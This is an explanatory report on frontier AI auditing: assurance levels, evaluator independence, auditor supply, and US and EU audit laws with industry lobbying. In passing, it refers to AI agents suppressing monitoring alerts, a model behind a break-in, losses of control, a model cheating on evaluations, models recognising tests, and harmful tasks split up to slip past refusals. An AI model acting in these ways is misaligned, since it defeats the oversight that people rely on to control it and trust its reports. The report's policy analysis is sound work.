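Even an auditor whom the company can't choose, pay or dismiss may see too little to justify a firm conclusion. "Outside experts reviewed the model" could mean that they spent three weeks sending prompts to one chatbot or a year inside the company. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that people who rely on an audit can tell how much it establishes. Six of the 48 authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to benefit if audits become normal, but the paper openly states how little audits can establish so far.

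### Why audit the company and not just the model

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled. The developer may also use an unreleased research model with wider permissions, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A week after the audit, the developer may loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool. The chatbot may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but carry it out in small steps as part of an agent. Or thieves may copy the weights from a badly guarded training cluster and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

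They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models (even those used only internally) and the software around them, its chips and how it uses them, its information security, and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors should look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's relationships with chatbots, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents, and it covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI or did no great harm.

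Boeing's 737 MAX shows why audits should cover how a company makes decisions. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. By then, the American aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management, which testing a part wouldn't have revealed.

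### The four levels

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs below are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026. The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can establish | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
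| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its chain of thought, some internal documents | That system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff from several departments | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled, if nobody is deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
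| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Even determined, well-funded deception would come to light | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

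Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though they counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that some other industries wouldn't call an exercise at that level an audit.

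The autumn's embedded evaluations seem to be at about AAL-2. Apollo Research has enough time and records at OpenAI for that level, but OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo talks to. Transluce's six weeks are short for AAL-2. METR has unusually free contact with Anthropic's staff, but AAL-3 requires knowledge of a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds by default. AAL-3 also bars the audited company from paying the auditor, so Accenture couldn't reach that level at Anthropic under their present deal, regardless of its access.

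Brundage and colleagues add two rules that would make any level more informative. An audit's conclusions should lapse once the conditions behind them change, for instance when the company replaces the model. And if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the missing evidence is unfavourable, as financial auditors may do. Transluce has promised to publish OpenAI's refusals, but it hasn't said it will count them against the company.

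### What each level could say about one claim

Suppose a developer lists 40 internal uses of its models and says, "Our safeguards cover all internal use." But the monitoring has failed on one of the 40, and a small research group is running a 41st that isn't on the list.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, talks to a few key people and tests the safeguards on one system. It can report that the policy covers internal use and that the safeguards on that system worked, but it has to take the company's word for everything else.

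At AAL-2, the auditor might check ten of the 40 uses against logs and records of decisions, which gives it a 25% chance of picking the one where monitoring failed. It can't find the 41st use by sampling the list, although somebody might mention it in an interview. If the auditor finds neither problem, it can truthfully report that the safeguards were working in all ten cases, and many readers will take this to mean the company's claim is true.

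At AAL-3, the auditor checks all 40 and keeps checking, so it finds the failure. It can look for unlisted uses through compute accounting, comparing the chips a company has with records of what they were used for. If the company has 100,000 chips and the records account for 97,000, the auditor asks about the other 3,000. That should expose a forgotten project but may not expose deliberate deception, because somebody who controls the records could make the hidden model look like an ordinary product.

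AAL-4 is meant to deal with that possibility. The chips would produce records the company couldn't secretly alter, several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. This is the only level at which an auditor could say that the safeguards cover all internal use even if the company were trying to hide something, though a completely new trick might still succeed.

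Part of the technology for this exists on a small scale. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The company could use one to show that the model it runs is the one the auditor examined, without handing over the weights. Such proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at scale. The software group OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on tests in which each side keeps its secrets from the other, but only with small systems that aren't in commercial use.

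### AEF-1 and the rules on independence

The assurance levels describe how much an audit can establish, while AEF-1, the standard Transluce will use at OpenAI, covers the conditions in which evaluators work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and four other groups founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose who they are, what they examined, what limits the company set on access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Their pay can't depend on their findings, and they must be free to choose their own methods instead of confirming tests that the company prefers.

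An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still learn very little, for instance if it had access to one chatbot for two weeks and disclosed that. Evaluators wrote the standard themselves, so it isn't surprising that critics such as Bak-Coleman find its questions about conflicts of interest too easy.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on independence, borrowed largely from financial auditing, but there are so few frontier developers and AI experts that the rules are hard to apply. One rule would limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from a single client, which in other industries is typically capped at 10% or 15%. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from frontier developers would need at least seven of them as clients to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit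 firms could also take on other kinds of work.

Another rule would require a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Applied strictly, it would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. As a compromise, someone who had recently left a developer could answer narrow technical questions for an audit team but not lead the team.

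Lead auditors should also own no shares directly in the company they examine, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. The ban is hard to apply because many AI experts were paid partly in shares of companies that aren't yet public, which they may not be able to sell quickly. Index funds are a further problem because an auditor with an ordinary pension may indirectly own part of several AI companies.

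These rules have little effect unless somebody enforces them. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, like the one America created for financial auditors after Enron, to oversee AI auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. They also suggest measuring how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. If auditors often disagree, a company could shop around for a lenient one.

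### Who the evaluators are, and how many

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of specialised evaluators probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in January. Their staff figures for METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute are approximate.

| Organisation | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| METR | 21–50 | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments announced in August 2026 |
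| Apollo Research | 15–20 | Not reported |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, of $13 million sought for two years |
| Accenture, including Faculty | Not reported | Expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |

Miles Brundage founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote audits and develop standards for them. It doesn't plan to conduct audits itself, so it doesn't directly add to the supply of auditors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that sees audits as a way to check compliance with its own standards. Some non-executive employees of frontier developers have also given money.

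METR's commitments are more than five times its 2024 contributions, but they may cover several years of work, so its annual budget has probably grown by less. Even so, at the prices in the paper, $71 million would pay for up to seventy AAL-2 audits, so METR, at least, is probably now limited more by staff than by money.

Few people have both the technical knowledge and an understanding of how companies govern themselves, and the developers they might audit often make them lucrative offers, as Kahn notes. Brundage proposes mixed teams, with perhaps a few people from an accounting firm, some security testers, someone from a safety non-profit and an academic. He and his co-authors also propose training graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. A large consultancy such as Accenture can recruit more people than METR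 can, though Accenture has other business with Anthropic to protect.

A rough calculation with invented team sizes illustrates which levels the field could supply. Suppose five developers each need an AAL-2 audit every year, and each audit takes six people six months. The total is 180 person-months, or a year's work for 15 full-time auditors. If AAL-3 took 40 permanent staff at each developer, the five would need 200 people, which could be most of the field. If AAL-4 took three independent teams of that size at each, they would need 600. This agrees with Brundage and colleagues' judgement that evaluators could probably cover the whole industry at the lower levels but couldn't immediately meet the demand at the highest.

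Even a good audit is small compared with the company it examines. Apollo's six people will put about 24 person-months into their work at OpenAI. The Superalignment team, with roughly 25 members at the end, did that much work in a month. A developer with 3,000 employees, to take a round figure, does as much in about 80 minutes of a working day. The comparison is a little unfair, since most employees don't work on safety and checking a claim takes less effort than building a model. But the difference in size means evaluators have to choose carefully what to look at. In its account of a meeting of government AI institutes, UK AISI lists as an open question what evaluators should prioritise, given their limited money, people and time.

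### What the tests can't yet show

More auditors wouldn't help much with questions that nobody knows how to answer. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Developers have an interest in saying this, since it makes slow progress easier to excuse, but people outside the industry agree. Participants at the institutes' meeting said that evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, don't always measure risk. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, looked at the wider field of AI assurance and found that few of the available resources cover the whole process, are ready to use, or come with evidence that they work in practice.

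Most tests look for harm in a single use of a system, so auditors learn little from them about harm to someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year. Brundage and colleagues also say that companies sometimes update a model halfway through an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the testers.

Governments have only recently begun to agree on good practice. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July, offers outside evaluators guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI describes the document as the network's first. A company that wanted a strict audit in 2025 would have had no such international guidance to use.

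This weakness limits what the assurance levels can guarantee. An auditor with complete access might be certain that a company had hidden nothing and still not know whether its model was dangerous. For instance, METR wouldn't have learned how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by seeing more of OpenAI's files. Auditors should therefore reach high assurance sooner for claims about what a company did, such as whether it kept its monitors running, than for claims about what a model might do.

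### Researchers without a contract

Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. The assessors' only agreement with the developer is its terms of service. Companies write these terms partly to stop misuse, but the terms can also prohibit a researcher from asking a model for dangerous advice to test whether it will give any. Brundage and colleagues write that such researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

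Some useful tests require breaking the rules. A criminal might split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send each from a different account. Researchers demonstrated this before developers found real users doing it. To learn whether a company would notice, a tester has to use ordinary accounts, because with special access the company would know whom to watch.

The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a legal rule or company promise that protects people who test in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow published rules, report their findings responsibly and avoid stealing or misusing sensitive data. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had done so. Companies could act without waiting for a law by publishing what testing they allow, setting up a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate, as software companies commonly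 do for people who report security flaws.

During a test, a researcher can look identical to an attacker. A company that suspends suspicious accounts immediately will therefore sometimes punish a researcher, but waiting will sometimes help a criminal. Restoring a researcher's account quickly once they have explained the test would reduce the harm without requiring the company to ignore suspicious activity.

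Auditors with contracts may also need some protection from lawsuits. If an auditor earns $500,000 for a report that cuts a company's value by $1 billion, even a weak lawsuit could ruin the auditor, so it might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues favour limited protection but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

Calls for legal protection go back some time. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, held a workshop on it where Rumman Chowdhury complained that AI companies write their own tests and grade themselves. The rights that Anthropic and OpenAI granted in the autumn of 2026 do little for independent researchers, because they went to organisations that the companies had chosen and signed agreements with. METR's right to publish doesn't protect a graduate student who discovers the same flaw, though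 the student may be freer to criticise the company because they have no privileged access to lose.

### Which problems the developers cause

Developers could remove several of these obstacles. They decide who gets access and when, and outside testers have rarely had a new model more than a few weeks before its launch. Developers also usually keep their contracts with evaluators confidential. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without saying who did it, so outsiders can't ask the testers what they were allowed to see. Companies often decline to rule out training models on an evaluator's questions, which could make a later model look safer than it is.

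Companies also make claims too vague for anyone to check, such as that their safeguards are "robust". An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as that monitors read every action agents took on a particular cluster in October. The four claims OpenAI gave Apollo to examine are less vague.

Other problems would remain even if every developer gave outside evaluators full access. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still couldn't tell whether they had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. The same access alone would not have helped an outside evaluator do better. Models that recognise when they are being tested are as much of a problem for a company's own staff as for METR.

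It is harder to say who is responsible for the shortages of staff and standards. Developers hire many of the people who could audit them, but any field this new would have few such people. Evaluators could agree on methods faster if confidentiality didn't stop them from comparing their work, but aviation and finance took decades to develop their standards even without that obstacle.

A developer that doesn't want to be examined can point to problems it didn't cause, such as weak audit methods. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and treats them as a complement to the companies' own. Weak methods are a good reason for an auditor not to claim high confidence, but they don't justify hiding the terms of a contract or refusing to show an evaluator the incident logs. They are a reason to share more, because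 evaluators need to compare their results with what happens inside the company to find out which of their tests work.

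## The first audit laws and how the companies lobbied on them

In 2026, METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators had only the rights that the companies they were examining had agreed to give them. Illinois was the first American state to put such a right into law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

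### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the limit by splitting its training into stages.

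From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check that it did. The framework has to explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The auditor also checks the company's reports on new models and the summaries it regularly sends the state about the risks of models it uses internally.

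The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the auditor checks whether it meets them. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A developer that promises only "appropriate" monitoring could pass with much weaker controls than a developer that fails after promising to monitor every internal agent. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This law would therefore have allowed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

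The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other. This would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor if Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture would count.

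The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Illinois doesn't require random assignment of auditors or repeat checks, the two safeguards that Gujarat adopted.

Auditors will get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can forbid copying and note-taking and make auditors read the materials on its premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks because the auditor still sees the evidence. But the Act gives auditors no explicit right to interview employees or run their own tests on a model. Its whistleblower section, like the one in California's SB 53, doesn't list auditors among the people staff can safely report a danger to.

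Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It can't remove material just because it is embarrassing. But the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, also gets the redacted copy and may therefore have to trust that the company's redactions are justified.

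The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second level of assurance at $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping the first audit could be lower than the cost of doing it at that level. The bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

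### Disclosure laws and a register of auditors

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies of the same size, use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and rely on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but don't require an audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

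| Measure | Does it require an outside assessment? | When it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | January 2026 | The company describes its own use of outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | No | January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Audits from January 2028 | The company writes the framework it must follow |
| California SB 813 | No | Criteria for assessors due by January 2028 | Nobody has to hire an assessor |
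| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | January 2029 | Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the riskiest models of companies that sign | August 2025 | Exceptions for similar models and for failed searches |

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires audits. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit under the state's standards will be relevant evidence but won't settle the case.

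The original bill was very different. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have given companies immunity from civil lawsuits if a private organisation had certified their AI. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and people harmed by a certified system might have had nobody to sue.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. Registered auditors can't examine their own work, which would rule out a firm like Goodfire if it had helped repair the model. They can't assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit also can't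 negotiate for a job with the company, as one of the people on METR's November assessment of Anthropic reportedly did. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them accept one as soon as it ends.

An auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's access. Registered auditors, at least in California, therefore have a legal duty to make the kind of disclosure that Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI. But an auditor that breaks the rules mainly risks removal from the register.

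### What Europe asks for, and when it doesn't

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market.

The Code lets a company skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one the company has already assessed. A company can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

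The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on every minor update, but the company first decides whether two models are similar enough. The second is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company that doesn't want one has little reason to search hard. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer that can't find a suitable auditor in 2028 will break the law. Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first, so there is a risk of bad audits in Illinois and of no audits in Europe.

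Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### From opposing SB 1047 to supporting audits

The companies' support for audit laws is recent. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have yearly independent audits from 2026. The bill would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, and banned them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused serious harm, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For the models the bill covered, that maximum would have been at least $10 million.

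OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open models, and Google also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it singled out the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

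By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position on state laws. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and the two Californian ones. It doesn't mention Google or Meta among the supporters. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company would still "prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level", but that California could help set the rules in the meantime.

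OpenAI may never have objected to audits themselves. SB 1047 combined them with a legal duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model. Illinois combines them with a duty to follow the company's own framework, which is much easier to meet.

Much of the opposition to California's new laws came from business groups. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, because nobody had objective standards for judging AI auditors. BSA, a software industry association, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own system. These objections are serious, but a company can also let its trade associations oppose a bill it would rather not criticise in its own name.

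The split is clearer in political spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants a single national policy on AI and has campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, so the money isn't direct evidence of OpenAI's position. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates who favour the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

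### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The companies' view of state law depends partly on what Congress might put in its place. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration to override state rules on frontier models. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill that July by a vote of 99 to 1 (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

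The current proposal would replace state rules with federal ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It was stricter than the Illinois law in several ways. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, systems and staff. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

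On 23 July they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for independent audits, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of licensed, competing verifiers, welcomed the bill. Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

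A licence that the government can revoke brings back some of what made the Gujarat experiment work, because an auditor could lose it by being lenient. Competition among verifiers could encourage leniency if developers choose the one that is easiest to satisfy. In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a vote in December.

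In the meantime, the federal government has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord covers Meta and xAI, which have been less willing to accept outside scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a signatory that hired a weak auditor, or none, would break no law.

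### Why companies might want to be audited

Supporting a bill that passes one chamber unanimously is fairly weak evidence that a company cares about safety, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have helped make the bill uncontroversial. To judge their motives, we need to look at which laws they supported and what else they asked for.

If the companies sincerely think audits reduce risk, they should want good audits. They should ask legislators, for instance, to let auditors interview staff or send the attorney general an unredacted report. They should also oppose a federal law that overrides state laws without requiring audits itself. Anthropic has the better record here. It opposed the ten-year ban when there was no strong federal law to replace state rules, and Amodei's November proposal to require embedded evaluators would go well beyond the Illinois law.

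Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would mostly impose new costs on its rivals. The wish for equal rules explains much of the companies' lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic both spend time and computing power on outside evaluators, while xAI reported in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Companies that already use outside evaluators gain if their competitors have to bear similar costs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, which also lets a company use one set of procedures for all of them.

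A company that wants equal rules may still care about safety. As with pausing, a company frightened of AI may not want to act alone, so it would want a law for the same reason as a company that cared only about money.

Audit costs offer little support for another suspicion, that large companies welcome regulation because smaller ones can't afford it. A $1 million audit would cost 0.002% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year and 0.2% for one just over the $500 million threshold. The smaller company's share is a hundred times larger but still small, and companies below the threshold don't need an audit. The suspicion would be more plausible if OpenAI or Anthropic lobbied to lower the threshold, or for expensive requirements that don't depend on size.

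The companies may also be supporting mild laws to prevent stricter ones. OpenAI's record fits this explanation best, since it opposed SB 1047, backed the milder state laws and still prefers federal rules. But the federal draft had more frequent audits and much larger fines than the Illinois law, so a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to trade the Illinois law for it, unless it expected Congress to weaken the audits and keep the ban on state laws. If Congress does that, OpenAI's response will reveal more about its motives than its support for the Illinois law did.

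### Investigations under older laws

The state and federal governments haven't waited for the audit laws to take effect. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of states that demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in.

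California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He also said OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

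The suit claims under state law that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and that its testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, pay $2,500 per violation, and change how it works. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only about $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more.

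Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told the attorney general's office about the 80 incidents, and the complaint also cites its public report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. Using a company's disclosures against it could make other developers more reluctant to publish bad news about their models. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, because companies couldn't legally withhold the information to avoid a lawsuit.

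The reporting rules in Illinois have gaps too. A company must report most kinds of incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the damage reaches the catastrophic level. On the public evidence, the Hugging Face attack met neither threshold. It might have counted as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but that category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued about either condition.

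### What a law can and can't supply

The Illinois law will create regular work for auditors. An accounting firm deciding whether to train AI specialists can now expect several large clients to need an audit every year, whether or not their executives still want one. The law also makes it harder for a company to punish an auditor by refusing all outside access, since it must still admit someone. But the company can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

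Requiring auditors to use reliable methods doesn't create those methods. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard exists for judging whether a frontier model might deceive its developer. California's AB 1405 makes this gap more explicit, requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The bill's opponents see the lack of standards as a reason to wait, but companies and auditors have less reason to develop standards that nobody has to use, and a fixed date gives them a deadline.

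The timing could still cause trouble, because the first auditors, whom the developers will have chosen, will probably set the standard themselves. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, when California's agency should have only just finished its criteria for assessors. California's register doesn't have to open until 2029.

If a framework requires a model to pass a test for deception before release, an auditor in 2028 should be able to find out whether it passed, but may have no good way to tell whether the model recognised that it was being tested.
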